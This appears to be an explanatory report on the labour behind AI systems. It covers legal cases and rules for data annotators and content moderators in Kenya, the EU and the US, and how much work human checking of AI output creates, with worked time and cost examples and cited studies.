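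These cases are good evidence that annotators can lose their jobs when a client leaves. The evidence that clients push down wages is weaker, because Silva worked from public sources and did not examine the contracts or compare prices. One supplier, TELUS, has acknowledged the risk that clients with more bargaining power will demand lower prices.

Clients also choose which conditions to impose. Amazon checks the cybersecurity of the annotation firms it recommends to cloud customers, and whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that it checks the firms' pay or working conditions. Amazon replied that its general supplier standards require safe conditions and respectful treatment. A company that can check a supplier's cybersecurity could presumably check what it pays its workers too.

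The case against making clients responsible is that buying something is different from employing the people who make it. A customer who orders a cake doesn't employ the baker, and the bakery knows its staff and the local law better than the customer does. But the comparison is less convincing if the customer also supplies the oven, times each step and provides a third of the bakery's income.

### Whether Meta can be sued in Kenya

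Kenyan courts have considered these questions mainly in cases about content moderators. In May 2022, Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023, the labour court refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because Meta offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya (Nothias, 2026).

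A second case began in March 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran. More than 180 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

On 2 June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta "owned the job" and that Sama was merely its agent, foreman and manager, according to Mwananchi. He based this partly on the fact that the moderators worked on Facebook's own software. Kenya's Employment Act includes an employer's agents, foremen and managers in its definition of an employer, so a company can be a worker's employer even if another company signed her contract.

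A Kenyan judge ordered Sama to keep paying the content moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. These were interim orders, which protect the parties until the court decides the case. Foxglove, which supports the claimants, described the decision in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) as probably the first of its kind in the world.

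Those orders proved hard to enforce. Meta agreed to mediation in August 2023 and had 21 days to settle, but the talks failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time". DW's *Kenya* reports that in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt, though the judge said the case would get priority if the parties did not settle.

The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead in Kenya. The labour court again postponed its ruling in the second case in February 2026, according to Tech-ish. In April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, more than three years after they filed the claim, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

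The moderators had asked for $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, and that Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November, after the April ruling, The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation for affected workers.

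Subcontracting has helped other people to sue Meta in Kenya. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse the company of amplifying hateful posts during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued. Meta's contractor Sama ran that centre.

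No annotator has yet benefited from a ruling like the one in June 2023, but its reasoning could extend to someone like Grace, because Meta provided her work, her software and much of the monitoring. The reasoning would apply less well where an outsourcing firm used its own tools and divided its staff's time among many clients.

### Fairwork's assessment of Sama

Sama invited Fairwork to inspect its East African operations in 2023. Fairwork's researchers scored it zero out of ten, then raised the score to five after Sama supplied more evidence and promised 24 changes. In October 2025 they scored it three and found too little evidence that Sama had made seven of the promised changes.

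The fall from five to three does not mean conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies in force and promises that had led to concrete improvements. Some conditions had improved, including how well people's contracts matched the length of their projects.

Sama earned its three points for paying at least the minimum wage, for safe working conditions and for decent contracts. It raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238, and called this a living wage. But its calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants, so the salary suits a single person better than a parent.

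Annotators also described being "benched", or left unpaid between contracts while they waited to hear whether Sama would renew them. Someone on the lowest salary who was benched for two months of the year would average about 25,700 shillings a month. Workers said they worked longer hours and kept quiet about problems because they feared their contracts wouldn't be renewed.

Fairwork based the assessment on documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers. Sama refused to allow access to its sites or a survey of all its staff. The researchers recruited interviewees through unions, worker groups and social media, so people with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. Fairwork also cautions that a missing point means only that it could not confirm compliance.

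Sama responded to criticism during the second assessment by making or promising 22 changes, such as counting compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time. But nobody outside the company could require it to keep its promises, and its clients were not part of the assessment. Fairwork now runs a certification scheme that encourages AI developers to write labour standards into their contracts with suppliers.

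### The end of the Meta contract and of Sama

Sama announced redundancies on 16 April 2026, after losing Meta's contract, affecting 1,108 people, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work.

Grace said her managers blamed the loss of the work on the Swedish newspapers' investigation into footage from Meta's smart glasses. She recalled that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story appeared, and that managers later began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. Meta said it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards. It didn't have to say which standards, and the annotators could not dispute the decision.

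Kenyan law gives redundant employees at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Grace had worked for Sama for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings a month, so ten completed years would be worth about five months' pay. Fixed-term contracts with gaps between them make such a claim harder, because an employer can argue that each contract was a new job. Grace said Sama offered the redundant workers only counselling.

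In November, Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was closing down and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026) reviewed the letter for *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

These events can be read as a sign that accountability is working. Moderators with little money sued Meta, one of the world's largest companies, and established that it could not avoid the Kenyan courts by hiring a contractor. Journalists exposed the private footage, and Meta dropped a supplier that it considered below standard. Suppliers now know that poor conditions can lead to years of litigation, and their clients know that they may be sued too.

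The other reading is that the harm fell on the workers, who lost their jobs. Most of the people who lost work in 2026 were annotators, while the best-known lawsuits concern moderation that Sama had stopped three years earlier. Annotators who had never sued anyone lost their salaries, and Meta could buy the same labels elsewhere. If clients respond to bad publicity by leaving, workers who know about abuses have a strong reason to keep quiet.

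Sama's loss of a major contract seven months before its liquidation is at least as plausible a cause of its closure as the lawsuits it blames. It survived almost four years of litigation while it still had Meta's business. The lawsuits may have weakened it, but a company in liquidation has an interest in blaming them.

Both readings are partly true. The lawsuits could make Meta answer for people who had worked on its projects, but no rule required the company to leave gradually or to pay for the consequences. Paying all 1,108 people three months' wages at Sama's lowest salary would have cost about $790,000. If a client promised such a payment when it signed the contract, the supplier's staff would have less to fear from a scandal.

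Whether the client is liable also matters more when a firm is liquidated. If the firm has $1 million left and owes $10 million, its creditors get ten cents on the dollar on average, and former employees may have to wait behind creditors with stronger claims. If the court also holds the client liable, the employees can collect the rest from a company that still has money.

A Spanish lawsuit tests whether workers can challenge layoffs that follow the loss of a client. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. A minority union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, alleging that they were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those affected had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).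 The main unions, however, had agreed to the redundancy terms.

### Kenya's bill to limit liability

Kenya's government wants more outsourcing, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in services delivered online. Gathimba argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side. While Fairwork was preparing its 2025 assessment, Parliament was considering the Business Law (Amendment) Bill 2024, which could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five workers linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged the bill in court.

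Supporters of the bill can argue that a firm facing years of litigation will open its next office in another country, and Sama's closure makes that argument more persuasive than it was in 2024. But liability also gives firms a reason to prevent harm. Without it, a company that pays for good counselling must compete on price with one that doesn't.

If Parliament limited the liability of outsourcing firms but not of their clients, workers could still sue a client such as Meta. If it limited the liability of both, a labeller with recurring visions of what she had read might have nobody to claim compensation from.

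### The international convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the convention covers online work such as data labelling as well as taxi rides and deliveries. It requires governments to classify workers by how they actually work and are paid, so a clause calling someone a contractor does not determine their status, though the convention does not ban self-employment.

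Some protections cover every platform worker:

- freedom of association and collective bargaining;
- freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination;
- a safe and healthy working environment;
- timely pay, with clear information about deductions;
- a written explanation and review, on request, of automated decisions that seriously harm their work.

The convention gives only employees the right to at least the minimum wage and to compensation for work expenses. For other workers, governments only have to consider whether a minimum wage should apply. A crowdworker could demand a review if a program suspended her account, but if she is genuinely self-employed, the convention doesn't guarantee her a minimum rate of pay.

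The right to bargain collectively could remove the kind of antitrust obstacle that American crowdworkers face. A country that ratified the convention would have to let self-employed annotators bargain together, and they could then try to negotiate a minimum rate, which the convention doesn't guarantee them.

Platforms cannot avoid the convention's rules by hiring through an intermediary. According to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, governments must define the joint responsibilities of platforms and intermediaries. The AI developer that buys the finished labels is often neither a platform nor an intermediary, so the convention may not cover it.

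The convention binds only countries that ratify it, because an ILO vote does not change national law. Delegates from governments, employers and unions all vote, so a large majority does not show how many countries will ratify it. The United States, where many annotation companies have their headquarters, voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. The ILO also ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

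### The European presumption of employment

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, targets misclassification, which means treating workers as self-employed when they meet the legal tests for employees. It applies to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

An annotator in Lisbon who works through Outlier and claims to be an employee would first point to facts suggesting that the platform directs and controls her. For example, it might fix her rate, record her screen and be able to suspend her account. If those facts amount to control under national law and practice, taking account of the EU court's judgments, the law presumes that she is an employee, and Outlier would have to prove that she isn't. Without that presumption, she would usually have to prove that she is one, although the platform holds most of the records.

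The European Commission's original proposal listed five signs of control and would have triggered the presumption of employment if a platform met any two. Governments could not agree on the list, and the final directive lets each country set its own test. Two annotators with the same contract and the same software could therefore be classified differently in Portugal and Poland.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Belgium and Portugal have had a presumption of employment for platform workers since 2023. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, not annotators. Workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an annotator whose government is late has to wait for the national law.

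The directive also protects self-employed people from some kinds of algorithmic management. Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. These rules would apply to Outlier's screen captures and suspensions even if its annotators were found to be self-employed.

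### Misclassification suits in the United States

American annotators have relied on lawsuits instead. In 2012, crowdworkers sued CrowdFlower for paying less than the federal minimum wage. CrowdFlower, which passed Uber's selfie checks to workers in Gray and Suri's example, settled in 2015 for about $585,000. Some workers received money, but no court decided whether they were employees, so the case set no precedent.

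Annotators sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI in May 2025. They alleged that the companies called them contractors to avoid paying for all their hours. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's compliance with federal wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

California is a favourable place for such claims because its test starts from the assumption that a worker is an employee. To treat her as a contractor, the company must show all of the following:

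1. She is free from its control in doing the work.
2. The work is outside the usual course of its business.
3. She has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The second condition is the hardest for an annotation company to meet, because it sells annotation. A university that hires a freelancer to label one dataset could meet it more easily. Federal law is less favorable to workers. Its test is whether someone depends economically on the company, judged by the whole relationship, and no single fact is decisive.

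Companies try to limit these risks in their terms. AppliedAI's *Opus Partner Marketplace ToS*, which covers people who build and run automated workflows, requires them to "assume all liability for proper classification" as contractors. But a court decides whether someone is an employee by looking at how she works, and it can disregard the contractor label.

Clauses that stop workers from suing together are a more serious obstacle. A worker who has lost $300 in unpaid time will rarely hire a lawyer, but 10,000 such workers together have a claim worth $3 million. Silva cites a Brazilian investigation that found such a clause in the terms of a crowdwork platform used by Google.

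### Which annotators these rules reach

Misclassification law does little to help workers like Grace, whose employer already classified her as an employee. She needed a secure contract and a client that shared responsibility for ending it. The table compares her position with a crowdworker's.

| Rule | Hired annotator at an outsourcing firm | Crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's "owned the job" reasoning | Possibly, if the client controls the work; the rulings so far concern moderators | Untested |
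| Convention 193 | Probably only if the work comes through a platform | Yes, in countries that ratify; minimum wage for employees only |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Adds little if she is already an employee | Yes, if she works in the EU |
| US misclassification law | Only if the firm treats her as a contractor in the US | Yes, if she works in the US |

None of these rules directly covers AI developers that buy labels. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closer, because it requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them. Silva considers it a possible way to hold companies accountable, although the EU has recently weakened it.

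Some annotators are not covered by any of these rules. A self-employed crowdworker in Cairo who labels chatbot replies for an American platform cannot use the European presumption of employment, because she doesn't work in the EU, and US wage law does not cover work done abroad. Unless Egypt ratifies Convention 193, she can rely only on Egyptian law and the platform's terms.

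## Whether human oversight of AI saves labour or adds it

Checking a model's answer usually takes less time than producing one from scratch. But a model can produce far more answers than people ever did, and the person checking them may already have a full-time job.

Oversight may save labour because a good answer is usually easier to recognise than to write. A lawyer can read in ten minutes a contract that took an hour to draft. Human work often needs checking too. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human revisers changed 52.2% of the segments in drafts by human translators. If a translation needs a reviser anyway, a good machine draft saves the translator's hours and adds little to the reviser's. If cheap drafts lead people to translate ten times as much text, there is more to check, but most of that text would otherwise have stayed untranslated.

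The opposing case is that much of this checking is work nobody had to do before. When a university introduces a chatbot, somebody must read its conversations with students even when the answers are right, and there is more to read as students use it more. Each check looks too small to need a budget, so the work tends to go to teachers, nurses or translators whose other duties stay the same.

Both arguments can be true of the same workplace. An employer can cut the time per item and still increase total hours, or cut total hours and shift the remaining ones to people who aren't paid for them.

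### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Labelling restaurant reviews or correcting a brochure's translation would not normally count as high-risk.

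The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
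- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

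The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a maximum workload for overseers, or requires a deployer to pay them extra or reduce their other duties.

In December 2026, Article 14 did not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

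One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). How much labour Article 14 creates will depend partly on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist might cover whether the company has named an overseer and installed a stop button. An experiment could involve planting errors in the output and counting how many the overseer caught, which would cost more but would also show whether the overseer had time to read the output.

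### When checking is quicker than doing

Oversight saves time on each item when:

checking time + (error rate × repair time) < time by hand

Suppose an annotator needs 60 seconds to label a comment by hand. She can check a model's label in 25 seconds, but 20% of the labels are wrong, and each of those takes her another 70 seconds to correct and record. She then averages 25 + (0.2 × 70) = 39 seconds per comment, saving 21 seconds. If half of the model's labels were wrong, she would save nothing.

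If a rule requires a second person to spend 25 seconds checking each label, the average time rises to 64 seconds, which is longer than labelling by hand. The table shows what happens when the number of comments also grows.

| Arrangement | Comments | Seconds each | Total hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | 1,000 | 60 | 16.7 |
| Model and one checker | 1,000 | 39 | 10.8 |
| Model and two checkers | 1,000 | 64 | 17.8 |
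| By hand | 10,000 | 60 | 166.7 |
| Model and one checker | 10,000 | 39 | 108.3 |
| Model and two checkers | 10,000 | 64 | 177.8 |

A team that used to label 1,000 comments by hand and now checks 10,000 labelled by a model has gone from about 17 hours of work to 108. Whether the model saved labour depends on what the team would have done without it. If the team would have labelled all 10,000 by hand, the model saved 58 hours, but if it would have stopped at 1,000, the model added 92 hours of work and produced 9,000 more labels. With one checker per comment, total labour falls only if the volume grows by less than about 54%.

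Models are so cheap that a large increase in the volume of annotation is plausible. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and models at marking errors in machine-written texts. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and a model cost $3.60, at April 2025 prices. For $500, the model could have marked almost 139,000 texts. People checking just 1% of those would have to read nearly 1,400, more than the 1,000 texts that crowdworkers would have marked for the same money.

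### Checking only a sample

Few organisations could afford to check everything at that scale. If the team in the example checks a random tenth of its 10,000 labels, the work takes 10.8 hours, less than it used to spend labelling 1,000 items by hand. The team can also estimate the model's error rate at between about 17.5% and 22.5%. But even if the checker catches every mistake in the sample, about 1,800 wrong labels remain in the other 9,000.

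A sample can easily miss rare errors. If the model failed to recognise threats in ten of the 10,000 comments, there is about a 35% chance that the sample will include none of those ten.

Teams can do better by choosing what to check. A common method sends people the items on which the model reports low confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses disagreement between independent models instead, since a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose two models disagree on 3,000 of the 10,000 comments, and those include 1,500 of the 2,000 errors. Checking and repairing them takes 50 hours. A random check of 3,000 comments would take 32.5 hours and find only about 600 errors. However, the targeted check misses the 500 comments on which both models made the same mistake, and the checker can't estimate how many there are without also checking a random sample of the rest.

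Checking only a sample suits a dataset better than decisions about people. A sentiment filter can still learn from data with some wrong labels. If the 10,000 items are job applications, however, 1,800 applicants may have received a wrong assessment that nobody checked, and they gain little from the employer knowing its error rate.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a distinction between a person whose approval the process needs before it can produce any output and one who stands outside the process and can correct it. They call the first a gate and argue that a gate who approves outputs as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A rule requiring approval of every output could therefore create the most work and still catch few mistakes.

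### The work that automation leaves behind

Better models should shorten the repairs, but they may not shorten the job by much. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and operators have to do the rest and also watch the machine. Operators must take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but they now get little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training their operators.

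A new model might cut the error rate in the labelling example from 20% to 5% but leave subtle errors that take 200 seconds each to repair. The average time per comment would then fall only from 39 seconds to 35. Even if the model were never wrong, the annotator would still spend 25 seconds checking each comment until somebody decided that she could check fewer.

Bainbridge had control rooms in mind, where an operator may have to act within seconds. An annotator can usually take her time over a difficult comment, so the warning about losing skill applies to her more than the one about sudden takeovers. Keeping up the skill need not take much time. If she labels one comment in 20 by hand, her average time per comment rises from 39 seconds to about 40, and the team also gets some labels that the model didn't influence.

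### Post-editing and its pay

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. Agencies usually pay less per word for it because they assume it is faster. The translator earns more per hour only if the time she saves more than makes up for the lower rate.

Suppose a translator works at 500 words an hour for 10 cents a word and earns $50 an hour. An agency then offers her 5 cents a word for post-editing. She would have to correct 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. If she manages 750, each word takes her a third less time, but her hourly pay drops to $37.50, while the agency's cost per word falls by half. At about 6.7 cents a word, she would still earn $50 an hour and the agency would save a third.

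A fixed rate per word also makes the translator bear the cost of a bad draft. If the machine translation is so poor that she has to start again, she is back to 500 words an hour but still earns 5 cents a word, or $25 an hour. This gives her a reason to leave doubtful sentences unchanged. An hourly rate would move the cost of bad drafts to the agency, which chose the software.

Post-editing speed is hard to predict, even with tools designed to improve it. *QE4PE* (2025) timed translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, some with likely errors highlighted. The highlights made the Italian translators significantly faster but made little difference to the Dutch ones. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without, in some cases taking twice as long. Editing time varied a good deal with language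 and subject, and highlighting alone did not predict it. These results make a flat discount for all post-editing hard to justify. They don't show how much time post-editing saves over ordinary translation, because all the translators were correcting a machine's draft.

Replacing the human reviser with another model may not save labour. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis*, human revisers left almost half of the segments in human drafts unchanged, while language models given the same job changed 87% to 99% of them. If a person then has to approve each change, they would have at least 870 changed segments to read for every 1,000 in the draft, compared with 522 from a human reviser.

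### Correcting labels that a model has made

Controlled studies have produced conflicting results on whether model-assisted labelling saves time. *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest saving, from a laboratory study that timed eight experienced annotators. The annotators broke opinions in restaurant reviews into four parts. For "The pizza was delicious", an annotator would select "pizza" as the subject and "delicious" as the opinion, then choose a category for the food and mark the sentiment as positive.

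Hellwig and colleagues had each annotator label 50 examples with a model's suggestions and 50 without, on separate days. They varied which condition came first and which set of examples went with it, so that practice would not favour either. With suggestions, the average time per example fell from 34.8 seconds to 24.2, or by about 30%. They mention larger savings in earlier work, including 36% for labelling X-ray images and 73% for labelling propaganda in tweets. They did not test whether the suggestions affected the labels' accuracy.

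Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found no saving in labour in a much larger experiment. They recruited 410 crowdworkers on Prolific to mark which themes, such as reasons for hesitating over a vaccine, appeared in quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw a model's suggested labels, either as a list or already highlighted on the form.

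| Discussions | Suggested labels | Seconds per quote |
|---|---|---:|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | GPT-4, in a list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, in a list described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | Llama 3.1, in a list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, in a list | 84.4 |

Workers with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some or all of the added time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the suggestions did not speed workers up than that they slowed them down. The extra question cannot explain why workers took less time with highlighted labels than with listed ones, since both groups answered it.

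The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results. An annotator who selects phrases and fills in four fields can save many clicks by accepting a suggestion. A worker who ticks boxes beside a list of themes spends most of her time reading and thinking, and the suggestions give her more to read. Hellwig and colleagues also used trained annotators, who may judge suggestions faster than crowdworkers. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving both groups both tasks.

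Smaller studies also have mixed results. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about a third less time to verify a model's sentiment and emotion labels than to label texts without them. This figure is rough because the first round had only two annotators and 40 texts. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers a more demanding task, in which annotators identify the situation a word evokes and the part each phrase plays in it, such as the buyer and seller in a sale. Using a model reduced the time per sentence only slightly, and the researchers concluded that speed was not the best argument for using one.

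### How the error rate changes the time

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a case in which correcting a program's output became faster as the program improved. An annotator corrected the program's analysis of the grammar of medieval Latin documents. After each of nine rounds, the corrected sentences helped to train the program for the next. In the first round she changed 54.3% of its answers and took 2.57 minutes a sentence. By the last few rounds she changed roughly 14% to 18% and took half a minute a sentence.

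The improvement in the program cannot explain the whole drop in time per sentence. If the time had fallen in proportion to the number of corrections, a sentence would still have taken about 40 seconds at a correction rate of 14%. The expected time should be even higher, because checking takes some time even when nothing is wrong. The annotator probably also became quicker with practice, or the later sentences and corrections were easier.

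The correction rate then stopped falling, which the researchers attributed partly to sentences with ambiguous grammar. The annotator has to make a judgement on those whatever the program suggests. The whole project took 33.2 hours, including the slow early rounds, so a team with only a few hundred sentences to label might finish before the program became useful.

### Speed and independent judgement

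Model suggestions may save time partly because people think less for themselves. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers often adopted the model's labels, which changed the overall results, although they did no worse on questions testing whether they understood the task. The models also scored higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people working without suggestions.

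A team can avoid this by hiding the model's answer until the annotator has given her own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. But then she does the whole task by hand and also compares the answers. If the comparison takes ten seconds, the comment that took her 60 seconds now takes 70. In return, the team gains accuracy. In *WhoSaidIt*, the model flagged the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, which human annotators had overlooked.

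Saving time therefore partly conflicts with keeping the check independent. A sensible compromise is to hide the model's answers from annotators on a random sample and show them on the rest. If the two sets of labels differ a lot, the model's answers are probably influencing annotators too much.

### What the audit of NLP papers cost

In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, using a model greatly increased the number of annotation tasks coded. People coded 72 tasks for about €6,300, and the model coded 2,667 for €8,300. At the human rate, those 2,667 would have cost about €233,000.

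The hours that Kunilovskaya and colleagues report for professors, postdoctoral researchers and students seem to add up to about 160, or just over two hours a task. At that pace, the full set would have needed nearly 6,000 hours, which a small research group would never have found. The model made a larger study possible, and that study created about 160 hours of human work, so it would be misleading to say that the model saved 6,000 hours of labour.

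The costs per task also cover somewhat different work. At least two people coded each of the 72 tasks and settled their disagreements, while the model's answers for the 2,667 went into the dataset without individual human checks. With up to 26 details per task, the model gave about 69,000 answers. If about 80% of them were right, as on the 72 tasks, roughly 14,000 differ from what the team would have decided. That error rate may be acceptable for describing trends across a field, but not for criticising an individual paper, a use the researchers warn against.

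### Clinicians who check drafted notes

Doctors check a model's writing when they use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The savings look largest when researchers count only documentation time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care appointments. Documentation took up 36.3% of the appointment without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a fall of 69%. But whole appointments, including the time spent reviewing and editing the draft, were not significantly shorter.

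*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* used records of real emergency visits. After allowing for differences between patients and visits, doctors spent 72.6 seconds (28%) less per visit on documentation during their shift when they used an AI scribe. That is about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients. The researchers did not assign scribes at random, so doctors may have used them more often for visits that were easier to write up.

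The estimated saving can be much smaller when a study includes a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which the average time on notes fell from 5.3 minutes a visit to 4.8 among scribe users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among doctors in the same organisation who did not use a scribe. The users' time fell by 30 seconds, only 12 seconds more than the non-users'. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that difference adds up to four minutes.

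Doctors may also overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most of those surveyed reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. Computer logs showed that the 57% who used the scribe most spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered everyone and asked about a different part of the day. Doctors said that writing notes felt less of a burden, but their symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

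These results support the view that checking is quicker than writing, at least for medical notes. Scribes save time in several settings, but much less than the 69% suggests, and it is unclear who benefits. An emergency doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours spends an average of 24 minutes on each. If the scribe saves her 24 minutes a shift and the hospital gives her a twenty-first patient, she works as long as before. That patient is seen sooner, which is a good use of the time saved.

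### Who does the checking and who pays for it

Two employers can save the same amount of labour but treat people very differently. Suppose a company pays annotators $15 an hour to label the 1,000 comments from the earlier example. It then buys a model and chooses who will check the labels.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Paid hours | Wage bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators label by hand | 16.7 | 16.7 | $250 |
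| Annotators check the model | 10.8 | 10.8 | $162.50 |
| Salaried staff check it on top of their other work | 10.8 | 0 | $0 |

Checking takes 10.8 hours in both of the last two arrangements. In one, the annotators lose about a third of their income from the job but are paid for all the time they work. In the other, the annotators lose the job, and salaried staff do the checking as unpaid overtime. This unpaid version would look the most efficient in the company's accounts.

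Automated checks can also create paid work for people far from the company that uses them. In Gray and Suri's example, Ayesha compared selfies of Uber drivers. The software presumably cleared most drivers without help, leaving much less work than if people had checked every photo, but the remaining cases were handled by someone in an insecure job paid by the piece.

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students, in addition to teaching weekly tutorials and grading exercises. Each tutor had to read and comment on at least five conversations a week. If each student had one conversation a week, the tutors' combined minimum of 40 would have covered about a quarter of the conversations.

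The tutors found the work tolerable but repetitive, and doubted that their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to test the quality of the feedback first, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. Later, a filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting and let the tutors focus their effort, but it could not show them whether a student had benefited. Eight people on one course are too few to show how overseers feel in general, but reading selected past conversations is likely to become a common form of oversight as more organisations use chatbots.

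The assistant might have saved the tutors time elsewhere, for example if students came to tutorials with fewer questions. To find out, the university would have to record the hours tutors spent on reviews, teaching and grading, and compare them with the hours spent on a course that had no assistant. If each review took 12 minutes, five a week would take an hour, and the university could either cut an hour of grading or pay for the extra hour. Article 26 does not specify either remedy, though a regulator could reasonably decide that an overseer without time to read the conversations lacks the "necessary support".

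## Who is in a position to oversee AI well

An overseer with enough time to read a model's answers may still not recognise a wrong one, or may have no way of stopping it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

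- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which means being alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to other people's interests.

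Suppose a housing charity's chatbot tells a tenant that she must leave her flat in two weeks, when the law gives her two months. Each of the following overseers lacks only one of the conditions and lets the answer through.

A housing lawyer who sees an AI's mistake and clicks "reject" has no power to correct it if the button only adds a line to a file that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of control a pseudo-option, and give the example of a broken stop button.

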